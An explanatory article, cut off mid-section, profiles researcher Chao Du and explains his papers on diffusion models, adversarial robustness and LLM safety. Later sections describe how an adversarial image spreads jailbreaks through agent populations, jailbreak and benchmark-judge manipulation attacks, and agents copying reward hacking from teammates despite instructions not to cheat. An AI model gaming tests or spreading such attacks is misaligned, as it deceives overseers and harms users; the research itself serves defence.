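# Chao Du: career and research in machine learning

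## Who is Chao Du, and where has he studied and worked?

Chao Du is a machine learning researcher who works mainly on generative models. He received his doctorate from Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2019 and later became a senior research scientist at Sea AI Lab in Singapore. He is known in AI safety mostly for *Agent Smith* (2024), a study he wrote with seven colleagues on how one compromised AI agent can compromise a large group of others. He has also worked with some of them on other attacks against language models and on training these models to reason.

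A generative model learns the distribution of its training data and produces new samples, such as images or text. A diffusion model is a generative model that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a clean sample is left. A large language model (LLM) learns from a large amount of text to predict what comes next, and generates text by repeating that prediction. A multimodal model takes in images or other media as well as text. Researchers call a model an agent when it acts over several steps, with memory, tools or contact with other models.

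Much of the research on how machine learning models fail starts from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make a model get them wrong. For example, an image classifier may mislabel a photograph after pixel changes that no person would notice. Adversarial training trains a model on such examples so that it learns to resist them. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its safety training should prevent. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a person or a program scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

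### A name that many researchers share

Many scientists are called Chao Du, so any account of Du's career has to distinguish Du's work from theirs. The computer science bibliography dblp has only a disambiguation page for the name. In December 2025, that page held 205 records that dblp's editors had not assigned to anyone. These records include work on quantum error-correcting codes, on optical-fibre sensors and on measuring chlorophyll in lakes from satellite images.

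Those are unlikely to be confused with machine learning, but another Chao Du publishes on cloud computing with a group of Microsoft researchers. That group started with topics like locating faults in data centres, but since 2023 it has also written about LLM agents, for instance in *TaskWeaver*, a framework for building them. A reader looking for the Chao Du who co-wrote *Agent Smith* could easily mistake these papers for his. They almost certainly belong to someone else, because the co-authors are different and the papers continue through years when Du was in Singapore. Cunxiao Du is also easy to confuse with Chao Du, since they share an initial and appear next to each other on several papers.

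Du's homepage is the safest source for identifying him, and his account on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and papers, links to it. His co-authors also help identify him, because the people on the homepage's paper list recur across most of his publications.

### Tsinghua and Alibaba

According to that homepage, Du received a B.Eng. in 2014 from the Yao Class, a selective undergraduate computer science programme at Tsinghua named after the computer scientist Andrew Yao. He stayed at Tsinghua for a Ph.D., which he finished in 2019 under Jun Zhu and Bo Zhang in TSAIL, a machine learning group in the computer science department. This is consistent with dblp, where the papers he wrote with both advisers run from a 2015 preprint on training deep generative models to two conference papers in 2020.

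The evidence for the next few years is thinner and comes from French Tech Journal's unofficial staff tracker for AMI Labs, a start-up that becomes relevant to Du's career in 2026. According to the tracker, Du did research internships at Microsoft Research Asia and NVIDIA, worked as a researcher at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba from 2019 to 2022, and moved to Sea AI Lab in 2022. The tracker gives no dates for the internships, and Du doesn't mention them or Alibaba on his homepage.

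Du's publication record makes the Alibaba years plausible. Papers on online advertising appear under his name between 2020 and 2022, as one would expect from a machine learning researcher at an online retailer. His joint papers with Tianyu Pang, a younger student of Zhu's who became his most frequent co-author, stop after a conference paper in early 2020 and resume in January 2023. That gap would fit a job in industry followed by a move to a laboratory where Pang also worked. Neither point independently confirms the job, since the bibliography does not show which Chao Du wrote the advertising papers. The tracker is the only source for the internships.

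### Sea AI Lab, Tianyu Pang and Min Lin

Sea AI Lab is the research laboratory of Sea, the Singapore company that owns the shopping platform Shopee. Its scientists publish at the main machine learning conferences, often on subjects with no obvious connection to shopping. Du advertises positions there for research scientists and interns to work on diffusion models and LLMs. The lab's staff also worked on Sailor2, a family of language models for South-East Asian languages, whose several dozen authors include Du, Pang and Lin. Students from local universities work on many of the lab's projects and are often the first authors.

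Pang began his doctorate under Zhu in 2017 and finished it in 2022, so he and Du overlapped in the group for about two years. He became known for his work on adversarial robustness, the study of how well models withstand adversarial examples, and was on teams that won several competitions in attacking and defending image classifiers, including one at NeurIPS in 2017. He and Du released their first preprint together, with Zhu, that same year, and their first two conference papers followed in 2018.

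Before joining the lab, Min Lin earned a biology degree at Peking University and a doctorate at the National University of Singapore, then held a postdoctoral post at Mila, the AI institute in Montreal, according to French Tech Journal. Lin is best known as lead author of *Network In Network* (2013), which introduced global average pooling to image recognition. An image recognition network of this kind produces maps showing where in a picture it has detected each feature, and global average pooling reduces each map to its average value before the network classifies the picture. Many later designs adopted this method. Lin's first papers with Du date from 2023.

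Du, Pang and Lin often published together. ML Anthology, a catalogue of machine learning papers, has 69 entries under Du's name, or 62 distinct titles after removing seven workshop versions of papers that also appear as conference or journal articles. Pang co-authored 50 of the 62, Lin co-authored 33, and 30 include both. At least three of the 62 look like the work of other people named Chao Du: two 2021 papers by the Microsoft cloud group and one from 2015 on reconstructing the shape of shiny and transparent objects. Excluding those three papers, Pang co-authored all but nine of Du's papers in the catalogue. The share is higher for the Singapore years, when Pang co-authored 46 of 50.

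These are minimum figures, because the catalogue leaves out preprints and some conferences. They also don't measure how much each person contributed, which on a paper with many authors can range from the main idea to a few comments on a draft. Pang is the more frequent coauthor in the catalogue, but Lin co-wrote all eight of the papers Du selected for his homepage, and Pang co-wrote five.

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), one of the last papers Pang, Du and Lin wrote together, addresses a weakness in Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm for reinforcement learning on LLMs. An LLM writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Training shifts those probabilities and can become unstable if they shift too far in one step. To limit this, PPO divides a token's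 new probability by its old one and stops pushing it further once the ratio leaves a fixed range, typically 0.8 to 1.2.

A ratio is a poor measure of how much the model has changed. If a rare token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO limits the update, although only about one percent of the total probability has moved. If a token that the model was almost certain to choose drops from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is about 0.81, just inside the range, so PPO doesn't limit the update even though 19 percent of the probability has moved to other tokens. PPO therefore slows harmless changes to rare tokens, which are often the ones a model needs to explore new lines of reasoning, and can fail to limit damaging changes to common ones.

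The group's alternative, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), limits training updates according to how much probability has shifted at that point in the text. Calculating this shift exactly over a whole vocabulary would take too much memory, so Qi and colleagues use approximations that need less memory. In their tests on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, a 30-billion-parameter model learned faster and more stably with DPPO than with GRPO, a common variant of PPO.

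### The moves of 2026

The paper appeared at the ICML conference in 2026 and lists Sea AI Lab as the affiliation of all three core team members, but at least one of them had left the lab by then.

Pang left first. Sun (2026) reported in *Another Young Scientist Joins Tencent as Principal Scientist of Hunyuan* that he announced his move on the social network Xiaohongshu on 29 January, saying he had joined the team behind Hunyuan, the family of AI models of the Chinese internet company Tencent. KrASIA's *Tencent hires Pang Tianyu for Hunyuan* reports that Tencent confirmed the appointment, with 4 February as his first day and multimodal reinforcement learning as his field.

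He seems to have continued the research on PPO at Tencent. On Hugging Face, the page of Tencent's multimodal reinforcement learning group lists both Pang and Xiangxin Zhou, who shared first authorship of the DPPO paper. The group's papers include a version of DPPO for image-generating models. TechNode (2026) reported that Tencent merged its language and multimodal teams into one department in July, and that Yonglong Tian, formerly of OpenAI, now heads the multimodal models.

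Lin and Du appear to have gone to AMI Labs. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, co-founded the company in Paris to build world models, which are systems that predict how a situation will develop and what an action will change. EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, reported that AMI Labs raised US$1.03 billion in a first funding round announced on 10 March 2026. The investors included Du's former employer, Sea, and Singapore's state investment company, Temasek.

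In June 2026, French Tech Journal's online list of AMI Labs staff named Lin as head of AMI Singapore and Du as a member of the technical staff there. The list is the only direct evidence that Du moved, but its biography of him still describes him as working at Sea AI Lab, under a heading that places him at AMI Labs. Its entry for Lin gives 2024 as the end of the job at Sea, which is hard to reconcile with the affiliation on a 2026 paper. No announcement by AMI Labs or Du is known.

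The evidence that Du stayed at Sea AI Lab is also weak. His homepage still gave it as his employer in April 2026, but the page was out of date, since it listed as a preprint a paper that had been accepted at ICLR 2026. The DPPO paper also lists him at Sea AI Lab, but it lists Pang there too, months after Pang had joined Tencent. Authors commonly list the employer for whom they did the work.

Du probably did make the move, though a single unofficial page is not enough to establish it. The tracker's June list has four people in Singapore, and three of them, Lin, Du and the engineer Xinyi Wan, came from Sea. Sea had helped to fund the start-up, so it seems more likely that the three left for it together than that the list includes one of them through a clerical error. The start-up's subject would be familiar to Du, since two of the eight papers on his homepage, both written with Lin and without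 Pang, are about world models.

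## What did he work on before language model safety?

Du worked on both generative models and robustness from his doctorate onwards. ML Anthology lists four robustness papers from 2018 to 2020 that he wrote with Pang, the first author of each: *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks* and *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (both 2018), *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) and *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (2020). Over the same period, Du wrote about generative models with other members of Zhu's group, mainly Chongxuan Li and Kun Xu. In 2023, he and his colleagues in Singapore combined the two subjects by using images from a diffusion model to train more robust classifiers.

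### Making an ensemble disagree

An ensemble is a group of networks whose predictions are averaged. It can help defend against adversarial examples because an attacker has to fool the whole group, but an example built to fool one network often fools others too, especially if they learned similar things from the same data. Pang, Xu and colleagues tried to prevent this in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) by training the networks together so that they agree on the right label but disagree about the wrong ones.

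To measure disagreement, they take the probabilities that each network gives to the wrong labels and rescale each list so that, as a vector, it has length one. These lists become the columns of a matrix M, and the ensemble diversity is

$$\mathrm{ED} = \det(M^{\top}M)$$

This determinant is the squared volume of the shape the vectors span. It is 0 if any two networks divide probability among the wrong labels in the same way, and 1 if no two networks give probability to the same wrong label.

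Suppose two networks classify a picture of a dog and both assign "dog" a probability of 70 percent. If both put the other 30 percent on "cat", their predictions are identical and the diversity is 0. If one puts it on "cat" and the other on "truck", the diversity is 1. If one puts it all on "cat" and the other splits it evenly between "cat" and "truck", the diversity is 0.5. The ensemble predicts "dog" with the same confidence in all three cases, so this kind of diversity need not reduce accuracy.

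The training objective rewards the logarithm of this diversity, along with the entropy of the averaged prediction, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. Pang and colleagues proved that the diversity term has no effect without the entropy term, because the networks could then reach the best score by giving the true label 100 percent probability, leaving none on the wrong labels to diversify.

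They tested ensembles of three small networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. One of the seven attacks they tried, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes the pixels in several small steps, each in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. When PGD could change each pixel by up to 1 percent of its range, an ordinary ensemble classified 23.4 percent of the images correctly, and the diverse ensemble classified 48.4 percent correctly. At 2 percent, the figures were 6.6 percent and 30.4 percent. The diverse ensemble was also slightly more accurate on unaltered images, although each of its networks did worse on its own. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

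Those results are hard to compare with later ones because the attacks were weak by today's standards. PGD took only ten steps, and the usual test now allows changes of about 3 percent. RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, does not list the ensemble method in its CIFAR-10 table. It does list four other defences from 2019 and 2020 that keep less than 2 percent accuracy under its stronger attacks. The method from the 2020 softmax paper keeps 43.48 percent, about the same as the 44.04 percent of an early, larger network with ordinary adversarial training, so the new loss function has no clear advantage in that table.

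### Early generative models and the Alibaba years

Du's first-author paper from the doctorate, *Collaborative Filtering with User-Item Co-Autoregressive Models* (2018), applies generative modelling to recommendation, predicting what a user will like from the ratings of many users. *To Relieve Your Headache of Training an MRF, Take AdVIL* (2020), with Li as first author and Du as second, is about an older kind of generative model, the Markov random field, which scores each combination of variables by how well their values fit together. Turning a score into a probability requires dividing it by the sum of the scores for all possible combinations, and 100 on/off variables have about 10³⁰ combinations. AdVIL estimates that sum with a second distribution that is easier to sample from, and trains the model and this distribution against each other. The "adversarial" in its full name refers to this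 training, not to adversarial examples.

Du's research at Alibaba is harder to trace. One paper from that period, *A Bayesian Approach for Subset Selection in Contextual Bandits* (2021), can be linked to him through his co-authors, Jialian Li and Zhu. In a contextual bandit problem, a program repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the result of the option it chose. Online advertising is a typical case, since a shop learns whether a customer clicked on the advertisement it displayed but not whether they would have clicked on another. The paper may come from his job at Alibaba or from his last years at Tsinghua.

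### Generating images without a neural network

Du's main first-author paper from Singapore was *Nonparametric Generative Modeling with Conditional Sliced-Wasserstein Flows* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). Its method moves a cloud of random points until it has the same distribution as the training images. Most generative models are neural networks that learn from data by adjusting millions of parameters, but this method uses no network. It builds on the basic method introduced in *Sliced-Wasserstein Flows* (2018).

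The method needs a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the points of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. Finding the plan with the least movement takes a lot of computation for images, which have thousands of dimensions, but in one dimension it only takes sorting. If the samples are at 0, 2 and 5 and the data at 1, 4 and 9, the best plan matches them in order, so the samples move by 1, 2 and 4. The squared distance is the average of the squared moves, which is 7.

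The sliced version reduces the hard problem to many easy ones. It picks a random direction θ, projects every sample and every training image onto it, and compares the two resulting lists of numbers. Averaging over all directions gives

$$SW_2(p,q)=\left(\int W_2^2(\theta^{*}p,\ \theta^{*}q)\,d\lambda(\theta)\right)^{1/2}$$

where p is the distribution of the samples, q that of the data, θ\*p and θ\*q are their projections, and λ weights all directions equally.

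Generation then works as follows:

1. Start with samples of pure random noise.
2. Draw 10,000 random directions and, for each one, work out by sorting how far every sample should move along it.
3. Average these moves and shift every sample accordingly.
4. Repeat for 10,000 to 20,000 steps, until the samples look like the data.

This produces images but gives no control over what they show. To add control, Du and colleagues treated an image x and its label y as one long vector and matched the joint distribution of both. Each sample starts with a label drawn from the data and an image made of noise, so the labels have the right distribution from the start and only the images have to move. Once the joint distribution matches, images labeled "cat" are distributed like the cats in the data, because the joint distribution determines the distribution of images for each label. Running a separate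 flow for each label would also give control, but each flow would learn only from its own part of the data, and the approach fails if labels are rare or continuous.

For this to work, the flow has to leave the labels where they are and move each image roughly as a separate flow for its label would. Du and colleagues observed in experiments, but did not rigorously prove, that this holds if the distribution of images changes slowly as the label changes. To ensure this, they multiplied the labels by a constant (10 in the experiments with classes), which spreads them further apart, and set any remaining movement of the labels to zero. The same method can fill in missing parts of a picture if the visible pixels are used as the label and the hidden ones as the image.

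Random directions through a whole image are inefficient, so they also used directions that cover only small patches, and worked from coarse structure to fine detail. They measured quality by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better ones. Without labels, their method scored 59.7 on CIFAR-10 and 38.3 on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, while the original flow scored above 200 and above 150. This was a large improvement for a method of this kind, and the results were close to those of some early neural networks, such as a 2017 generative adversarial network that scored 55.2 on CIFAR-10. The best diffusion models were much better, with scores of about 2 by then.

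One advantage of not using a network is that new data can be added by inserting numbers into sorted lists, whereas a neural network may lose old knowledge when it trains on new data. Du and colleagues suggested this for later work but did not test it.

### Diffusion images as training data

The other 2023 paper, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, combined generative modelling and robustness. Adversarial training needs far more data than ordinary training, and collecting more real images is not always possible. Earlier researchers had used diffusion models to produce extra images. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), with Du as third author, asked whether a better diffusion model would help more.

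Adversarial training solves a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x'),y)\right]$$

The inner part searches for the altered image x′, within a distance ε of the original x, on which the classifier f makes the largest error L. The outer part adjusts the classifier's parameters θ to reduce the average of that worst error. Wang and colleagues used a common variant called TRADES, which separates accuracy on clean images from stability under attack and balances the two.

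They replaced the older diffusion model with EDM, a newer one with an FID of 1.97 on CIFAR-10 compared with the older model's 3.17, and kept the existing training procedure almost unchanged. EDM generated images for each class, and each training batch contained 20 to 30 percent real images, with the rest generated. The largest runs used 50 million generated images, a thousand times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set.

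The best classifier correctly labelled 70.69 percent of CIFAR-10 test images under attack. The previous best without additional real data was 66.11 percent. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack rose from 34.64 to 42.67 percent. These results also beat classifiers trained with extra real images.

With one million generated images and the same large network, the better diffusion model gave a robust accuracy of 65.54 percent, only 1.3 points above the best earlier result with that many images. The advantage grew to 4.6 points in the longest runs, although the earlier group had used 100 million images and Wang and colleagues used 50 million. Better images seem to matter most when there are many of them and the network is large enough to learn from them. Very poor images clearly reduced accuracy. When the diffusion model took only five denoising steps, its FID was 35.54 and a smaller classifier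 reached 57.78 percent, compared with 63.35 percent with twenty steps.

The extra images also prevented robust overfitting, in which a classifier gets better at resisting attacks on its training images but worse at resisting them on new ones. Without generated data, the smaller classifier's robust accuracy peaked at 54.37 percent and fell to 45.29 percent by the end of training. There was no such fall with a million generated images.

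In April 2026 RobustBench ranked the result fifth on CIFAR-10. The top entry, from 2024, scored about three points higher, at 73.71 percent, and had used 300 million synthetic images. The 2023 classifier still ranked first on CIFAR-100. To make further gains, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) keeps the generated images and also trains the classifier to align its internal representations with those of a diffusion model.

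### When diffusion models copy their training data

By then Du was also co-writing papers on attacks against vision-language models, but he kept working on how diffusion models use their training data. During training, a diffusion model receives noisy versions of its training images and learns to remove the noise. The best possible solution to that task is known exactly and can only reproduce the training images, so it is puzzling that real models make new ones.

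The exact solution guesses the clean image as a weighted average of all training images. The weight of training image xₙ, given a noisy image z, is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert \alpha x_n - z\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where σ is the noise level and α is the factor by which the noising process shrinks the image. Suppose two training images have squared distances of 2 and 4 from z. If σ² is 1, the nearer one gets 73 percent of the weight. If σ² is 0.1, it gets more than 99.99 percent. As the noise disappears, the average therefore turns into a copy of a single training image.

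Gu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, measured when trained models come close to this. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. EDM trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images produced no copies among 10,000 samples. When it was trained on 1,000 images for ten times as long as usual, over 90 percent of its samples were copies.

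To compare models, they defined "effective model memorization" as the size of the largest training set from which a model copies at least 90 percent of its output. It was about 1,000 images for CIFAR-10 at full resolution. It rose to about 8,000 when they shrank the images to 8 by 8 pixels, and to about 5,000 when they made the network two and a half times as wide. The variety of the images made less difference than one might expect.

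Gu and colleagues' most surprising result was that random labels increased copying about as much as true class labels did, even though random labels carry no useful information about the images. When they gave each of the 50,000 images its own label, more than 65 percent of the model's output was copied, compared with none when they used no labels. A unique label seems to let the model retrieve one particular image.

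This could matter for text-to-image models, where many training images have their own caption. Gu and colleagues tested a simpler case by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, on 400 pictures. The model copied 22 percent of its output from those pictures when they all had the same caption, and 47 percent when each caption named one of ten classes. Both figures fell below 1 percent with 2,000 pictures. A form of fine-tuning that trains fewer parameters reduced copying to at most 9 percent with 400 pictures. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) later gave a theoretical explanation for text-to-image models, based on how the prompt steers each denoising step.

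### Tracing an image to its sources

Most generated images are not copies of training images, but training images still influence them. The direct way to find which ones did is to retrain the model without certain images and see what changes, which can take tens of thousands of training runs. Faster methods need access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2025), with Du as joint first author, avoids the retraining and the need for internal access by using the weights in the exact solution to measure influence.

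Weights for whole images only identify near-copies, so Zhao and colleagues compared small patches instead. They followed a theory by Kamb and Ganguli that diffusion models produce original images because they tend to combine local pieces of different training images. Their method adds noise to the generated image, compares each patch with every patch in the training set, and gives the most similar ones the highest weights. To score a training image, it adds up the weights of the image's 100 best-matching patches for each location and averages the result over five noise levels. The method can also highlight which parts of a training image matter.

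They checked the scores by training models on 64 random halves of the dataset and measuring how well the scores predicted the differences between the models. A perfect ranking would get 100 percent. For generated CelebA faces, the patch method got 13.9 percent, compared with 3.0 for CLIP, a network often used to judge whether two images are similar. D-TRAK, a method with full access to the model, got 16.8. The patch method achieves most of D-TRAK's accuracy, but even D-TRAK predicts only a small part of the effect of the training data.

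For each method, a second test removed the 1,000 highest-scoring training images, retrained the model and regenerated the picture from the same random seed. On CelebA, the median pixel change was 14.38 for the patch method, 13.18 for D-TRAK and 10.30 for CLIP. The patch method did best by this measure, but removing D-TRAK's choices changed the pictures' content slightly more, as measured by CLIP similarity.

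One objection is that the method doesn't examine the model, so it gives the same answer for every model trained on the same data and cannot show what a particular model learned. Zhao and colleagues accept this and describe the scores as a principled guess, which they defend by noting that the scores held up across different architectures and training methods. They also suggest using the method in copyright disputes over closed models, but it needs the full set of training images, which a company that keeps its model closed may well keep private too.

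## What did the safety papers find, and what was his part in them?

Du moved from image classifiers to language models through a study of systems that combine the two. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) tested models that take in an image and a question and answer in text. They found that an attacker could make several open models give a chosen answer by changing the image too slightly for a person to notice.

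A vision-language model that has been fooled may go on to write code or direct a robot, not just give a wrong label as a classifier would. Zhao and colleagues concluded that a system's robustness depends heavily on its most vulnerable type of input. So a developer who has trained a language model to refuse harmful requests in text can't assume the protection will hold once the model also accepts pictures.

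The study covered only open models, and the researchers fed the images in as files, so it doesn't show what happens when a camera photographs an altered object. Du later co-wrote *Adversarial Attacks Against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025), on commercial multimodal models. According to *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026), multimodal models, including closed ones, are still vulnerable to altered images.

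Du also co-authored several papers on jailbreaks, including *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses* (2024) and *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2025). These papers all show that safety training can fail under deliberate attack, sometimes even with extra defences in place.

### How a problem spreads between agents

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) studied groups of agents that talk to each other, rather than single models. In its simulations, one compromised agent caused nearly all the others to produce harmful output, without further action by the attacker.

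The runs that began with a single compromised agent had 256 or 1,024 agents, not the one million in the paper's full title. To save computation, the run with a million agents began with 1,024 of them compromised, about one in a thousand. Nearly all the agents produced harmful output within 32 rounds of chat. By the paper's formula, starting from one compromised agent would have added about 14 rounds at the fastest possible rate of spread.

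For defenders, the most useful part of the paper is a condition for stopping the spread, which Gu and colleagues derived by treating it like an infectious disease. In each round, the simulation divides the agents at random into pairs, in which one agent asks a question and the other answers. Only the asker can pass the problem on. The spread depends on two rates:

- The infection rate β is the probability that a compromised asker compromises a healthy answerer in one chat.
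- The recovery rate γ is the probability that a compromised agent recovers in one round.

If c is the share of agents that are compromised, it changes over time as

$$\frac{dc}{dt}=\frac{\beta c(1-c)}{2}-\gamma c$$

A chat can cause a new infection only if the asker is compromised and the answerer is healthy, which has probability c(1 − c). The 2 is there because each chat involves two agents. Subtracting γc accounts for recoveries. While few agents are compromised, 1 − c is close to 1 and the share grows at a rate of about β/2 − γ. The spread therefore dies out if

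$$\beta\le 2\gamma$$

and otherwise the compromised share settles at 1 − 2γ/β.

If 10,000 of a million agents are compromised, the infection rate is 0.8 and the recovery rate is 0.1, then 2γ is 0.2 and the condition fails. The next round adds about 3,960 infections while 1,000 agents recover, so the total rises to 12,960 and keeps rising until it levels off at 750,000. If a defence raises the recovery rate to 0.5, then 2γ is 1.0 and the condition holds. The next round still adds about 3,960 infections, but 5,000 agents recover, so the total falls to 8,960 and continues towards zero.

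A defence can therefore work without protecting every agent, either by speeding up recovery, as in this example, or by making transmission rarer. If the recovery rate stays at 0.1, cutting the infection rate from 0.8 to 0.2 would be enough. But the defence has to be in place early, because the time the infection takes to reach a given share of agents grows only with the logarithm of their number. If every possible transmission succeeds and no agent recovers, reaching the same share of a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than for a million.

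Gu and colleagues left the design of a practical defence as an open problem, though some of their tests are relevant to it. Each agent kept an album of recent images and recovered when newer images pushed the harmful one out. In one setting with 256 agents, cutting the album from ten images to two reduced the share of agents producing harmful output in round 16 from 78 to 54 percent. The share still reached 90 percent, but in about round 23 instead of round 18. Resizing, flipping and compressing the images also failed to stop an attack built to withstand such changes.

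In some of the failed attacks, agents kept passing the image on but mostly stopped producing the exact harmful output. Someone who monitored only what the agents wrote could have missed that the image was still being passed on.

The condition is proved for a simplified model. The proof assumes constant rates, but an attacker could respond to a new defence by finding an image that spreads more easily. It also assumes that agents pair at random, whereas agents in a company might always deal with the same few partners. Most of the simulated agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, a small open model from 2023. The attack also spread through a group split evenly between LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, but neither model is a good guide to how easily a current one would spread it.

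More recently, Vaid (2026) found evidence in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* that bad behaviour can spread between agents even without an altered image. The study examined reward hacking, or getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six frontier models. The agents were told not to cheat and were given programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. Seven percent of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94 percent of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record.

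Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours. Forty-four percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Cheating reached 34 percent of agents when the links were random and 26 percent when neighbours formed clusters. This fits the concern that random pairing overstates how easily cheating spreads, but the experiment was too small to settle the question.

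Catching cheats did not reliably stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. Warnings from honest agents worked better, holding cheating in the networks to 12 percent after three rounds, compared with 30 percent without warnings. In *Agent Smith*'s terms, a warning lowers the infection rate. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might also lower it, but Vaid left that for later research.

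The cheating did not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it could see an accepted cheat, and no agent cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems. The results support the general concern behind *Agent Smith*, but they don't test its inequality, since Vaid did not estimate rates of infection and recovery.

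### A constant answer that won a benchmark

Developers often compare language models by having another model grade their answers, which is faster and cheaper than asking people. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a reference model's and picks the better answer to each. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a "null model", which ignores the instruction and always returns the same text, could reach a win rate of 86.5 percent.

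The best model with a verified result had a win rate of 57.5 percent. Both figures are length-controlled, which means they correct for the judge's preference for long answers. The correction helped the null model because its answer was short. Without it, the null model's win rate was 76.9 percent. The null model also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, about the same as the best verified model, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, where the best verified score was 8.96.

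Human graders would have given the constant answer no wins. A high score on such a benchmark shows that the judge preferred a model's output, which is good evidence of quality only if the output wasn't written to influence the judge. Anyone who read a few of a null model's answers would spot the trick at once, but Zheng and colleagues showed that it also works when added to ordinary answers, and they warned that someone determined to cheat could make it harder to detect.

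They tried two simple defences. The first was to publish only reworded versions of the grading instructions and keep the real ones secret, but the constant answer still won 92.1 percent of the time with a smaller open model as the judge. The second was to filter out text to which a language model assigns a low probability, but a version of the answer with a 76.8 percent win rate passed the filter. A more capable judge may not help either. The hand-written version of the answer worked much better on GPT-4 than on smaller models, possibly because GPT-4 is better at following instructions, including ones it should ignore.

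These results don't apply to benchmarks that check answers against a known solution. Human voting doesn't completely solve the problem. Du and several of the same colleagues later wrote *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), about a leaderboard based on people's votes.

### Training a defender against a changing attacker

Safety training usually covers a fixed set of known attacks, so a model may fail when someone invents a new one. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, tried to keep the training up to date by making two models compete. It is the idea of adversarial training applied to text:

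1. An attacker model starts from strategies in ten published papers on jailbreaks and writes prompts for about 4,000 harmful requests.
2. Two other models judge whether the defender's answers are harmful. The attacker learns from its successes and failures while the defender stays fixed.
3. The defender trains to refuse the prompts that worked. It also trains on 20,000 ordinary conversations, so that it remains useful.
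4. The improved attacker and defender begin the next round.

Each round retrains the original defender instead of training the latest version further, to limit forgetting. The original defender, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, was already one of the most robust models available.

Wang and colleagues tested the defender on 100 new harmful requests. The attacker had eight attempts at each request and succeeded if any of them worked. Its success rate was 73 percent before the defender's first round of training and 4 percent after it. The attacker then adapted and raised the rate to 9 percent, which the defender's second round of training reduced to 7 percent. On six published attacks that the training had covered, the average success rate fell from 15 percent to zero, although a single attack had caused nearly all of the original failures.

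The attacker may have gained so little in the second round because the defender had become robust, or because the attacker had stopped improving. The attacker does seem to have slowed down, since its success rate against a separate model that never trained against it rose from 39 to 57 percent in the first round but only to 60 percent in the second.

The defender was also only partly protected against attacks not used in training. One such attack succeeded every time against the original defender and 38 percent of the time after two rounds.

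The defender's average score on ordinary tasks hardly changed, at 56.2 percent before and 56.3 after, but its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 75.4 to 68.5 percent, while its score on one coding test rose from 28.7 to 42.7. Wang and colleagues ran only two rounds and warned that more could make the model forget earlier training. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) raises a similar concern, that repeatedly rebalancing safety data and general data weakens a model's abilities. It proposes instead training a small add-on for safety after each round of attacks, leaving the main model unchanged.

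### Making removed concepts harder to restore

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer produces something, such as nudity or a copyrighted character. If the model's weights are public, anyone can train it further and bring the concept back. This is easier than it should be because the model retains related concepts, such as skin when the unlearned concept is nudity.

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, prepared models for this in advance. Their method simulates the malicious training and then adjusts the original weights so that such training works badly. In addition to the usual unlearning objective, it minimises

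$$-L(\theta';F)-\zeta\left[L(\theta';R)-L(\theta;R)\right]$$

where θ is the model before the simulated training and θ′ the model after it, F is the data for the removed concept, R is the data the model should retain, and L is its error in removing noise. The number ζ sets the balance between the two parts. Minimising −L(θ′; F) keeps the error on the removed concept high even after someone has trained on it. The part in brackets rewards damage to related knowledge, but only when the malicious training takes place. In effect, relearning the forbidden concept makes the model worse at the harmless ones it depends on.

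They tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 by adding it to existing unlearning methods, including ESD, SDD and RECE. They then trained the resulting models further on harmful images and gave them prompts chosen to elicit nudity. The table shows the percentage of generated images that contained nudity, which was 97 percent for the original model.

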